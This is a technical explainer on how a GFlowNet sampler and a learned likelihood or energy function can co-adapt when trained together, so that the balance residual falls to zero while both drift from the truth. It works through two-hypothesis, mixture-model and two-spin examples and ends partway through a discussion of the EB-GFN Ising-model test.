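# When a hypothesis sampler and its likelihood estimator are trained together

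## The two components and the residual that compares them

Bayesian inference works out how probable each of several hypotheses is, given the data. Machine-learning systems that use it often divide the job between two components. A *hypothesis sampler* draws candidate explanations, such as diagnoses, causal graphs, scientific theories or parse trees of a sentence. A *likelihood estimator* gives the probability of the observed data under any one candidate. When neither component exists in advance, both have to be trained, and the obvious check on their progress is to measure how far they disagree.

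That check can fail because the two components can change to fit each other until they no longer disagree, without either getting closer to the truth. This is called *co-adaptation*. An *anchor* limits it by constraining a component in a way that neither component can alter. Examples are fixed data, a known simulator and a frozen likelihood. Co-adaptation has some practical importance because of Scientist AI, a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes neural networks that approximate a Bayesian distribution over theories.

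### The posterior, and why nobody can list it

Write $T$ for a hypothesis and $D$ for the data. Bayes' rule is

$$P(T\mid D)=\frac{P(T)\,P(D\mid T)}{\sum_{T'}P(T')\,P(D\mid T')}.$$

The *prior* $P(T)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. In the Scientist AI proposal it measures simplicity, so if two theories explain the data equally well, the one with the shorter description is exponentially more probable. The *likelihood* $P(D\mid T)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

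Computing the numerator for a single hypothesis usually takes little computation, but the denominator sums the same product over every possible hypothesis. If a hypothesis consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are $2^{100}$ possibilities, or about $10^{30}$, and scoring a billion of them per second would take about forty trillion years. The number of possible trees or graphs also becomes unmanageable as their size increases.

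Markov chain Monte Carlo is the classical way to avoid the sum. It starts from some hypothesis, proposes a random change, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that uses only the ratio of two numerators, so the denominator cancels. A chain that runs long enough visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, but this can take a very long time if the good hypotheses form separate clusters (modes) with improbable hypotheses between them. Another way is to assume that the parts of a hypothesis are independent of one another given the data, which makes the posterior easy to write down but often wrong. *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem with this assumption on a toy dataset with four large clusters of points, each containing four smaller "petals" at fixed offsets. A given point might belong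 to the left petal of one cluster or the right petal of its neighbour, so an algorithm has to infer cluster and petal jointly. An algorithm that inferred them separately failed to recover the cluster centres even on this small dataset.

A third option is to train a network to do the sampling. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later draw takes a single pass through the network. Statisticians call this *amortized* inference. It depends on the posterior having some regularity, because the network must guess where unvisited modes lie from the ones it has already found. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *GFlowNet Foundations* that without such structure, training would be as intractable as the search it replaces.

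### GFlowNets and the trajectory balance loss

A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) is a network of this kind. It builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given non-negative number, the *reward*. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the finished objects are samples from the posterior.

To build a causal graph, for example, the network might start from unconnected variables and add one arrow at a time. Each partial graph is a *state*, and the empty graph is $s_0$. A trajectory is a complete path $\tau=(s_0\to s_1\to\dots\to s_n=T)$ that ends in a finished hypothesis $T$. Many trajectories can end in the same hypothesis. A graph with three arrows can be built in six orders, and the probability that the network produces it is the sum of the probabilities of all six. For larger objects, that sum is also intractable.

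The usual remedy is the trajectory balance loss, from Malkin, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. It needs no sum over paths, because it makes a demand on each path separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB}(\tau)=\left[\log\frac{Z\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right]^2.$$

- $P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})$, the forward policy, is the probability that the network takes this construction step from the state it is in. The product over all steps is the probability of the whole path.
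- $R(T)$ is the reward of the finished hypothesis.
- $P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)$, the backward policy, runs the construction in reverse. It gives the probability, starting from a finished object, of taking it apart in this particular order, and so it shares out the reward of one object among the paths that lead there. In the three-arrow example a uniform backward policy gives each order one sixth.
- $Z$ is a single learned number, an estimate of the total reward of all hypotheses together.

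The quantity inside the square brackets is the *balance residual*. It is zero on a path when $Z$ times the path's probability equals that path's share of the reward. If it is zero on every path, then summing over the paths that end in $T$ gives $Z\cdot P(\text{network produces }T)=R(T)$, because their backward shares sum to one. Summing over all $T$ then shows that $Z$ equals the total reward, so the network produces $T$ with probability $R(T)/Z$. If the reward is prior times likelihood, this is Bayes' rule, and $Z$ is the denominator, which is intractable to compute directly.

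If the loss is zero on all paths, the sampler draws each hypothesis with probability exactly proportional to the reward used in training, whether or not that reward is sensible.

The condition "on all paths" matters because training computes the loss only on the paths it tries. These may come from the current forward policy, a more random version of it, or the backward policy run from a known object. If training uses only the sampler's own draws, the average loss can be near zero while the sampler has a *missed mode*, a group of probable hypotheses that it never draws. The result therefore requires training paths with full support, meaning that every path has some chance of being tried. Mixing in a small amount of uniformly random construction is one way to ensure this.

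### Three errors

All of this takes the reward as fixed. Sometimes it is, because a formula or a simulator supplies the likelihood. Often there is nothing but a pile of data, as Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, point out, and then a second model has to learn the reward from that pile. Let the reward be $R_\theta(T)=p_\theta(T)\,p_\theta(D\mid T)$, a learned prior times a learned likelihood, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the estimator and the estimator now includes the prior. The sampler has parameters of its own, $\phi$. The residual becomes

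$$\delta(\tau)=\log Z_\phi+\sum_t\log P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1};\phi)-\sum_t\log P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t;\phi)-\log p_\theta(T)-\log p_\theta(D\mid T).$$

Changing either $\phi$ or $\theta$ can bring the residual to zero. With a fixed reward, the only way to make the two sides equal is to improve the sampler.

Three different things can now be wrong with the pair.

*Sampling error* is the gap between the sampler and the estimator's own posterior, the distribution proportional to $p_\theta(T)\,p_\theta(D\mid T)$.

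*Likelihood error* is the difference between the estimator and the process that generated the data. A sampler that follows the estimator perfectly reproduces this error.

*Meaning error* arises when the names of hypotheses no longer match their meanings. Suppose a system explains symptoms by "influenza" or "measles", and training has attached the rash to the word "influenza" in the prior, the likelihood and the sampler. The system still predicts symptoms as well as a correctly labelled one, so the error harms only people who read the names and act on them.

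The residual measures only sampling error. The true data-generating process does not appear in the formula, and the data enter only as an input to $p_\theta(D\mid T)$. Swapping the names of two hypotheses throughout leaves every term unchanged. An estimator that gave the data the same likelihood under every hypothesis would be useless, but the posterior would then equal the prior, which is easier to sample, and the residual could reach zero everywhere.

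Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in their work on Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish the trained Predictor, the Bayesian posterior it approximates, and the unknown true distribution. The posterior may itself differ from the true distribution if the data are thin or the prior is poor. They also ask that the broader pattern of evidence fix the meaning of an unobserved statement, because surface wording alone cannot.

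### Three routes of influence

Whether the errors grow together depends on how a change in one component reaches the other. There are three routes, and a system may have any combination of them.

The *gradient route* is open when training uses the residual to adjust the estimator as well as the sampler. Gradient descent on $\delta^2$ moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$2\,\delta(\tau)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\big[p_\theta(T)\,p_\theta(D\mid T)\big].$$

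A positive $\delta$ means that the sampler gives this path more probability than the reward warrants. The update then raises the reward, so the estimator assigns the data a higher likelihood under a hypothesis only because the sampler draws that hypothesis too often. A *stop-gradient* on the reward prevents this by letting the loss use the reward without changing the parameters that produced it. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues has the same effect, since its balance loss updates only the sampler.

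Even with the gradient route closed, the sampler still affects the estimator through the *data route*, because it determines the points on which the estimator trains. The estimator gets no direct evidence about hypotheses that the sampler never proposes. When the prior is learned, the estimator also comes to treat a missed mode as improbable, because the prior must sum to one and raising it on the sampled hypotheses lowers it on the rest. A sampler that trains on its own draws cannot easily recover the mode because, as Hu and colleagues explain, it gets no samples from that mode to correct it.

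The *weight route* exists when both components are parts of one network. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues note that a GFlowNet's last step already computes a quantity that should equal the reward, so the same parameters can serve as both sampler and reward function, which they call "appealing". But every update to the sampler then also shifts the estimator. A stop-gradient in the balance loss does not prevent this, because the parameters the loss can still change also belong to the estimator.

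### Two standard ways of training the pair

Joint training of this sort is much older than GFlowNets. *Expectation-maximization*, which Dempster and colleagues published in 1977, fits a model in which each observation $x$ has a hidden cause $z$, so that $z$ plays the part of the hypothesis and $x$ that of the data. It alternates two moves. The *E-step* holds the model still and infers the hidden causes, by bringing a sampler $q(z\mid x)$ as close as possible to the model's posterior. The *M-step* holds the sampler still and refits the model, by raising the average of $\log p_\theta(z)\,p_\theta(x\mid z)$ over the causes that the sampler draws for the real observations. Both moves raise the same quantity, the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

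$$\text{ELBO}=\log p_\theta(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. It covers sampling error, much as the residual does. The first term is the log-likelihood that the model gives to the actual observations. It constrains the model in a way the residual does not, because the observations are fixed and a model whose probabilities must sum to one cannot rate everything highly. Exact expectation-maximization completes the E-step every time. In practice the sampler is approximate, and its errors can reach the model through the training data, since the M-step learns from whatever causes the sampler draws. Hu and colleagues use a GFlowNet for the E-step and warn that it must keep up with the model's changing posterior, or it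 will bias the M-step and produce degenerate solutions.

The other long-established scheme trains an *energy function*, a network $E_\theta(x)$ that assigns a single number to each object, with low numbers for probable objects: $p_\theta(x)=\exp(-E_\theta(x))/Z_\theta$. Here the sampler draws whole objects of the same kind as the data, and the energy function plays the part of the likelihood estimator; the reward for a GFlowNet is simply $\exp(-E_\theta(x))$. The normalizer $Z_\theta$ is another impossible sum, but maximum-likelihood training needs only its gradient, and the gradient of the loss (the negative log-likelihood) comes out as a difference of two averages,

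$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big].$$

Gradient descent on the loss lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of *negative samples*, which are drawn from the model itself. These effects cancel when the energy gradient has the same average over the data and the negative samples. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) write the loss with a stop-gradient on the negative samples, so no gradient flows back through them, but training still depends on whatever supplies them. Zhang and colleagues state for the GFlowNet case that a learned sampler gives the right gradient on average if it matches the energy function exactly. A sampler that lags behind the energy function gives a different gradient. Dai and Du explain that for any fixed sampler, the objective, which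 also counts the spread of the sampler's draws, is only a lower bound on the true loss, so training can push the bound down without improving the likelihood.

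## A two-hypothesis example worked with numbers

The smallest useful case has one dataset and two hypotheses, A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The dataset has probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. The denominator in Bayes' rule is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the posterior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Because the exact posterior is known, it is easy to see how far a jointly trained sampler and likelihood estimator end up from it.

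### The sampler and the estimator meet halfway

The sampler here picks A or B in a single step. Only one path leads to each hypothesis, so the backward policy always equals 1 and drops out of the trajectory balance loss, as Whitammer and colleagues note in *Trajectory balance* for any problem where each state has a single parent. Write $q(T)$ for the sampler's probability of drawing $T$ and $L(T)$ for the estimated likelihood. The balance residual is then

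$$\delta(T)=\log[Z\,q(T)]-\log 0.5-\log L(T).$$

Suppose the estimator is already right, with $L(A)=0.8$ and $L(B)=0.2$, and so is $Z=0.5$. Only the sampler is wrong, because it draws each hypothesis half the time. The residual is $\log(0.25/0.40)=-0.470$ for A and $\log(0.25/0.10)=0.916$ for B.

Now let $u=\log[Z\,q(T)]$ and $v=\log L(T)$ be free numbers for each hypothesis, and train both on $\delta^2$ alone with the same step size $\eta$. One step of gradient descent gives

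$$u\leftarrow u-2\eta\,\delta,\qquad v\leftarrow v+2\eta\,\delta.$$

Each step multiplies the residual by $1-4\eta$, so with a small step size it shrinks to zero. The sum $u+v$ never changes, because each step adds to one number exactly what it subtracts from the other.

That fixed sum determines where the two end up. At any moment the sampler implies a likelihood of its own, $Z\,q(T)/0.5$, which is the value of $L(T)$ that would make the residual zero. At the start it is 0.5 for both hypotheses. Training keeps the sum of the two log-likelihoods constant and stops when they are equal, so each finishes at half the sum. On the ordinary scale, that is the geometric mean of the two starting values:

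$$L(A)=\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}=0.632,\qquad L(B)=\sqrt{0.5\times0.2}=0.316.$$

Training ends with the sampler assigning probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 to the two hypotheses, and with $Z=0.474$. The residual is exactly zero, but the sampler, the estimator and $Z$ are all wrong, even though two of the three were correct when training began.

The result depends on where the sampler starts. In the table below, $Z$ always starts at 0.5 and the estimator starts at the true values.

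| Sampler's start, A / B | What training may change | Final likelihoods, A / B | Final sampler, A / B | Final residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | both, equal steps | 0.632 / 0.316 | 0.667 / 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | both, equal steps | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.05 / 0.95 | both, equal steps | 0.200 / 0.436 | 0.315 / 0.685 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | both, sampler's steps ten times larger | 0.767 / 0.217 | 0.779 / 0.221 | 0 |
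| any of these | sampler only | 0.800 / 0.200 | 0.800 / 0.200 | 0 |

With equal steps, the final odds of A against B are the geometric mean of the sampler's starting odds and the true posterior odds. A sampler that starts at 0.2/0.8 has odds of 1 to 4, which cancel the true odds of 4 to 1, so the estimator ends up giving the dataset the same likelihood under both hypotheses. If the sampler starts at 0.05/0.95, the estimator ends up favouring B, even though the evidence favours A.

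More exploration would not help here, because each visit to a hypothesis leaves its sum $u+v$ unchanged. The endpoint is the same however often training visits A or B, as long as it visits both. Real networks share parameters between hypotheses and train $\log Z$ separately, so they would not reach exactly the geometric mean, but training would still stop wherever the two sides agreed.

In the last row, a stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing $L$, so only the sampler moves, and it reaches 0.8/0.2 from any start. Giving the sampler faster steps, as in the row above, gets it only part of the way there. A stop-gradient preserves the estimator's current likelihood, right or wrong, so freezing it at 0.6/0.4 would produce a sampler at 0.6/0.4.

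In *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026) give a general account of this choice. They treat learning as removing inconsistency between parts of a model, and they give each part a *control* value that sets how far training may change it. For example, there are three ways to resolve a disagreement between a classifier and a labelled example. Changing the network is ordinary training, changing the label to match the network's output is inference, and changing the input until the network gives the desired label produces an adversarial example. When they express GFlowNet training in this framework, they let training change the forward policy, and optionally the backward policy, but not the reward.

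They also discuss an agent whose beliefs, preferences and actions conflict. It could remove the conflict by changing its beliefs about the state of the world, which they call wishful thinking, but they object that this may bring more inconsistency later. That is a good objection when the agent will receive new observations. The pair above has one dataset and one loss, so no new observation arrives to raise the residual again.

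*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for networks that infer the parameters of scientific models. Prior times likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals the probability of the data for every hypothesis. The paper's *self-consistency loss* is the variance of the logarithm of that ratio, so it works like the balance residual without a separate $Z$ to learn. If the likelihood is known, only the true posterior minimizes the loss. If the likelihood is also learned, any pair in which the sampler is proportional to prior times estimated likelihood minimizes it. The paper's example pairs a sampler equal to the prior with a likelihood that is the same for every hypothesis, which is the second row of the table.

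They also prove the reverse, that a known posterior fixes the likelihood. With a single dataset this holds only up to a constant. A posterior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B implies that the data are four times as probable under A as under B, but likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1 fit it as well as 0.8 and 0.2. The estimator has to get the overall level from other data, or from the rule that each hypothesis's probabilities over all possible datasets sum to one.

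### A mixture that loses one of its causes

The estimator above had no observations to fit, but most real systems do. A mixture model shows how the sampler and estimator can still go wrong through the data route, even when no gradient passes from the residual to the estimator.

Suppose each observation is one binary feature with one of two equally likely hidden causes. The feature equals 1 with probability 0.9 under the first cause and 0.1 under the second, so half of all observations equal 1. The estimator starts with these true probabilities. The sampler should infer the cause of each observation, but it is defective and always picks the first.

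The M-step refits the model to the causes that the sampler drew. All the observations now belong to the first cause, so its prior becomes 1 and the second cause's prior becomes 0. Half of the observations show the feature, so the first cause's probability of producing it falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

The balance residual is zero. For either value of the feature, prior times likelihood for the first cause is 1 × 0.5, and a sampler that always draws this cause matches it with $Z=0.5$. For the second cause, both sides of the balance equation are zero. Whitammer and colleagues assume a positive reward so that the logarithm exists, and suggest small smoothing constants where it does not, but these would not restore the second cause. Forcing the sampler to try it would not help either, because its reward is now zero.

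The evidence lower bound (ELBO) also improves. The log-likelihood of a single feature is −0.693 nats (units of the natural logarithm) before and after the M-step, because the model produces a 1 with probability 0.5 in both cases. Before the M-step, the sampler's divergence from the model's posterior averages 1.204 nats, so the ELBO is −1.897. Afterwards, the divergence is zero and the ELBO is −0.693. The whole gain comes from changing the model to suit a bad sampler, which removes a real cause from the model.

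A fixed prior would have limited the damage. If the M-step could change the feature probabilities but had to keep the causes equally likely, the first cause would still move to 0.5, but the second, with no observations to fit, would stay at 0.1. An exact E-step would then attribute five-sixths of the 1s and about 36% of the 0s to the first cause, and the next M-step would set the two probabilities to 0.70 and 0.21. The model would again have two distinct causes, though their probabilities would not yet be 0.9 and 0.1.

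If the sampler instead picks a cause at random, ignoring the observation, each cause receives an equal mixture of 1s and 0s, and the M-step sets both feature probabilities to 0.5. The model keeps both causes, but the feature doesn't distinguish them, so the model's posterior equals the prior for every observation. Even an exact E-step would not change these parameters. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the posterior equals the prior if and only if the hidden variable is non-identifiable at the fitted parameters, which means that the data are equally likely under every value of it.

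The true model and the collapsed one fit single-feature observations equally well, so no number of such observations could separate them. The models can be separated if each observation has two features that are independent given the cause, each with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Under the true model, the two features usually agree.

| Features | True model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
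| 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The average negative log-likelihood is 1.165 nats per observation for the true model and 1.386 for the collapsed one. The gap of 0.222 nats is the information each feature carries about the other, which the collapsed model discards. Over 1,000 observations it adds up to 222 nats, overwhelming evidence against the collapsed model. The residual is still zero because the collapsed model gives each pair a probability of 0.25 and the sampler matches that too.

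Training may not correct the error even if it is detected. While the sampler keeps choosing the first cause, restoring the true feature probabilities and prior would lower the ELBO from −1.386 to −3.101, because the true model assigns very low probability to the sampler's choices. The ELBO rises to −1.165 only if the sampler changes as well. An M-step alone will therefore keep the collapsed model, and an E-step alone cannot recover the second cause because the collapsed model does not contain one.

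### When the truth minimizes both losses

Joint training can avoid drift. Suppose the estimator has its own data loss, which only the true likelihoods minimize. The balance loss is never negative, and it is zero when the sampler matches the estimator's posterior. An estimator with the true likelihoods and a sampler with the true posterior therefore minimize both losses at once, so they also minimize the sum of the losses, whatever the weights.

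Mishra and colleagues use the same reasoning. They call a loss *strictly proper* if only the true distribution minimizes it, and point out that a sum of strictly proper losses is strictly proper. With a known likelihood, the sum is still strictly proper even if the observations used for the self-consistency term come from a different distribution than the model assumes. When both networks are learned, Mishra and colleagues require a further loss, such as maximum likelihood.

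The argument assumes that the data determine a unique estimator, that the networks can represent the truth, and that training reaches the minimum using points that cover all the hypotheses. Drift becomes possible only when one of these assumptions fails. For example, the training points may not cover all the hypotheses if the sampler picks them.

The data can leave the likelihoods undetermined. In the single-feature mixture, any two feature probabilities that average 0.5 fit perfectly. Two features don't determine the likelihoods either, unless the features are known to behave alike. Suppose the first feature equals 1 with probability 1 under the first cause and 0 under the second, while the second feature has probabilities 0.82 and 0.18. The four pairs then have exactly the frequencies in the true-model column above, so maximum likelihood cannot distinguish this model from the true one.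 Yet for an observation of 1 followed by 0, this model gives the first cause probability 1, whereas the true posterior is 50/50.

A third feature can generally pin down the parameters. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) build on a theorem about hidden-class models with three observed variables. They prove that mixtures of binary features, with a fixed number of classes and enough features, have *generically* identifiable parameters, meaning that the parameter values the data cannot pin down form a set of measure zero. But a collapsed mixture, with both causes at 0.5, belongs to that set, and a poor sampler can lead joint training to it.

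Their result also holds only up to swapping the classes, so it doesn't determine which name belongs to which class. Allman and colleagues regard this *label swapping* as harmless for most practical uses of maximum likelihood, which is reasonable when a statistician inspects the classes and names them afterwards. If the names are chosen first and people act on them, a swap attaches the wrong names to the classes, and no number of unlabelled observations will correct it.

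Suppose a hypothesis has two yes-or-no parts, and the posterior gives probability 0.475 each to "both yes" and "both no" and 0.025 to each mixed answer. A sampler that draws the parts independently lacks the capacity to reproduce this posterior. *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* finds that, when the parts are strongly correlated, the best independent approximation settles on one of the two modes. With the numbers here, its equations give a sampler that answers "yes" to each part with probability 0.924, so it draws "both yes" 85% of the time and "both no" less than 1% of the time. If it settles on the other mode, these probabilities are swapped.

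That sampler's divergence from the posterior is 0.62 nats, and more training of the sampler can't reduce it. The ELBO subtracts this amount from the true estimator's log-likelihood. If every observation had a posterior of this shape, a wrong estimator whose posterior had independent parts would have a higher ELBO, as long as it fitted the data less than 0.62 nats per observation worse. Training that reached the minimum of the joint objective would then produce a wrong estimator.

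**Unfinished training.** With the original pair, A and B, a low residual can be misleading partway through training. We add a data loss of $0.01\,(\log L(T)-\log L^*(T))^2$ for each hypothesis, where $L^*$ is the true likelihood, as a simplified stand-in for labelled evidence that only weakly constrains the estimator. The truth is now the only minimum. With the sampler starting at 0.5/0.5 and a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows.

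| Step | Residual for A | Residual for B | Likelihoods, A / B | Sampler's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.800 / 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 10 | −0.004 | 0.008 | 0.635 / 0.314 | 0.667 |
| 100 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.647 / 0.303 | 0.680 |
| 1,000 | −0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.734 / 0.237 | 0.756 |
| 5,000 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.799 / 0.201 | 0.799 |

The residual falls by 99% within ten steps, but by then the estimator's error is close to its maximum. The data loss then takes thousands of steps to correct that error, so anyone who stopped training when the residual levelled off would have an estimator that is close to its least accurate.

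Two remedies change the timing of training. In *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) recommend giving the consistency loss a weight of zero at the start and raising it as training progresses, so that other losses train the networks first. They recommend this because they measure consistency on hypotheses drawn from the learned posterior, which is "spectacularly bad" early on. Hu and colleagues instead delay the estimator, allowing an M-step after a sampler update only if a moving average of the balance loss is below a threshold. This helps when the sampler lags behind, but the average can stay low even if the sampler misses a mode.

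**A sampler that picks the training points.** Suppose the estimator has the right likelihood for B, 0.2, but starts at 0.002 for A instead of 0.8, and is corrected only on hypotheses the sampler draws. A sampler that matches the estimator perfectly draws A about 1% of the time, so the first correction to A takes about 100 draws on average. If the estimator had started at 0.000002 for A, it would take about 100,000. The residual is zero for both hypotheses throughout the wait. Mixing in some uniformly random draws would greatly shorten the wait here, but in a space of $2^{100}$ hypotheses, random draws would almost never reach the right one.

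GFlowNets normally train in this way because, as *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) points out, the distribution of training paths depends on the current forward policy. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) says that, as a result, a few high-reward sequences dominate the updates when GFlowNets construct long sequences. Since many sequences share their opening steps, training keeps reinforcing the same openings and leaves the alternatives undertrained. A jointly trained estimator would then also train mostly on hypotheses with those openings.

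Reinforcement learning has a close parallel that uses only one network. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from each state, and the Bellman equation requires a state's value to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The same network estimates the values on both sides. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found that the mismatch between the sides is only weakly related to the error in the values, even when they considered every state and action, because errors on the two sides cancel. With finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the equation exactly. Suppose the data contain a step from state 1 to state 2 with no reward, but nothing about what follows state 2, and the discount is 0.9. If both true values are zero, a network that assigns 10 to state 2 and 9 to state 1 still satisfies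 the equation, and so does one that assigns 1,000 and 900.

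## An energy function and a GFlowNet trained on the same data

An energy function that learns from real observations has an outside reference, unlike a value function checked only against itself. In EB-GFN (energy-based GFlowNet), Zhang and colleagues train such a function and a GFlowNet sampler on the same dataset. The data are binary vectors, such as black-and-white images with one bit per pixel. There is no hidden cause to infer, so the sampler draws whole vectors.

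### One round of training

The sampler starts from a vector of $D$ blanks. At each step the forward policy chooses a blank position and writes a 0 or a 1 there, so the vector is complete after $D$ steps. The backward policy chooses a filled position and blanks it. Positions can be filled in any order, so $D!$ paths lead to each complete vector. The two policies share one neural network except for their final layers, and the energy function has its own parameters.

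Each round goes as follows.

1. With probability $\alpha$, the forward policy builds a vector from scratch. Otherwise the backward policy takes apart a randomly chosen real vector, and training uses the reverse of that as its path.
2. The trajectory balance loss on this path, with $\exp(-E(x))$ as the reward, updates the two policies and $Z$. It does not change the energy function.
3. The backward policy blanks $K$ positions of a real vector $x$, and the forward policy fills them in again, which gives a proposal $x'$.
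4. A test accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, $x$ itself takes the place of $x'$.
5. A gradient step on $E(x)-E(x')$ lowers the energy of the real vector and raises the energy of $x'$. It does not change the sampler.

With $K=2$, the backward policy might erase the second and fifth bits of 101101, and the forward policy might then fill them in to give 111101. With $K=D$, the backward policy erases every bit, so $x'$ is a fresh draw from the sampler.

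The energy function receives no gradient from the balance residual, so only the sampler adjusts to reduce it, whereas the sampler and estimator both adjusted for hypotheses A and B. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe this kind of training as an adversarial game. According to the energy function, the energy update makes the sampler's draws less probable than real data, and the sampler update makes them as probable as real data. An energy update therefore often increases the residual, which the sampler then has to reduce again.

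The backward paths in step 1 guard against one kind of missed mode. If the sampler never drew a certain group of vectors in the dataset, then with fresh draws as negative samples, the energy of that group would keep falling because no negative sample would raise it. Backward paths start from real vectors, so they train the sampler on that group. They don't help with a low-energy region that contains no data, and if the sampler never reaches that region either, neither update acts on it directly.

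### What a wrong sampler does to the energy function

The energy update is unbiased only when the sampler matches the energy function exactly. Bengio and colleagues don't expect an exact match in practice, because networks have limited capacity and training time is finite.

With $K=D$ and no accept-or-reject test, the negative samples are draws from the sampler. If the energy function is flexible enough, the data and negative-sample terms in its update then cancel on average only when the sampler reproduces the data. The energy function therefore ends up as whatever reward makes this sampler, with its flaws, produce the data.

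The effect appears with just two bits, written as spins $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are each +1 or −1. Their energy is $-2Jx_1x_2$, so a positive coupling $J$ makes them tend to agree. The average of $x_1x_2$ is $\tanh(2J)$, which is 0.380 at a true coupling of 0.2. Suppose the sampler draws from the energy function's distribution 90% of the time and fills in the bits at random the other 10%. Its average is then $0.9\tanh(2J)$, and energy training raises $J$ to 0.225, where this average reaches 0.380. The sampler's draws now match the data exactly, but the energy function overstates the coupling by 13%. The balance residual is small but not zero, about −0.03 when the spins agree and 0.07 when they differ.

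The accept-or-reject test reduces this error. It is the Metropolis–Hastings rule from Markov chain Monte Carlo, which accepts $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left[1,\;\frac{e^{-E(x')}\,P_B(\tau'\mid x')\,P_F(\tau)}{e^{-E(x)}\,P_B(\tau\mid x)\,P_F(\tau')}\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the path between $x$ and the partly blanked vector, and $\tau'$ is the path between that vector and $x'$. The numerator is the reward of $x'$ times the probability of moving from $x'$ back to $x$, and the denominator is the reward of $x$ times the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$. If the sampler proposes some vectors more often than their energy warrants, the test rejects the excess proposals. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ratio is always 1 when the sampler fits the reward perfectly, so every proposal passes.

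That proof needs the ratio as written above. The paper's own formula swaps the probabilities of moving there and back. With the swapped formula, a perfect sampler would have some of its proposals rejected, and a long run of moves would settle on a distribution proportional to the cube of the reward. The proof uses the correct identity, so this may be only a typo, but later papers on the method repeat the error.

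A Metropolis–Hastings move leaves the energy function's distribution unchanged, however bad the proposals are. If the energy function already matches the data, $x'$ therefore has the same distribution as $x$, and the two halves of the update cancel on average. In the two-spin example, a coupling of 0.2 would stay at 0.2 despite the faulty sampler. But the test does not ensure that training reaches the right energy function. EB-GFN makes only one move from each real vector, whereas exact sampling from a wrong energy function would need a long chain. If the test rejects every proposal, $x'$ equals $x$ and the update is zero even when the energy function is wrong.

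### Checking the energy against known couplings

Most evaluations of generative models use only samples, which would have revealed nothing in the two-spin example. Zhang and colleagues also tested EB-GFN on a problem where they knew the true energy function. They used the Ising model, a model of magnets from physics, which is a grid of spins with energy $-\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}x_ix_j$. They gave every pair of neighbouring spins the same coupling $\sigma$ and every other pair zero, and they wrapped the grid around at the edges so that each spin had four neighbours. They then drew 2,000 configurations from this model and tested whether EB-GFN could recover $J$ from those alone. The learned energy function was defined by a symmetric matrix, with 4,950 couplings to find on a 10 × 10 grid.

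With unlimited data, the averages of all the products $x_ix_j$ determine the couplings uniquely, so a wrong $J$ can come only from the sampler, unfinished training or too few samples. The tests used only forward paths ($\alpha=1$) and set $K=D$. The paper describes the negative samples as unconditional draws from the sampler, so the accept-or-reject test was apparently not used.

The score is the negative logarithm of the root-mean-square error between the learned and true matrices, so one extra point means an error about 2.7 times smaller. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same matrix with negative samples from 100 steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo, using either Gibbs sampling or a variant, Gibbs-With-Gradients, that uses gradients to choose which spin to change. In *gfnx*, Tiapkin, Agarkov and colleagues (2025) later repeated the EB-GFN test with their own software.

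A matrix of zeros provides a useful floor. On the 10 × 10 grid, 4% of the entries equal $\sigma$, so predicting no couplings at all gives an error of $0.2\sigma$. The scores in the "no couplings" column follow from this, if the logarithm is natural. (In base 10, a score of 6.1 would mean an error below one in a million, which 2,000 samples could not support.)

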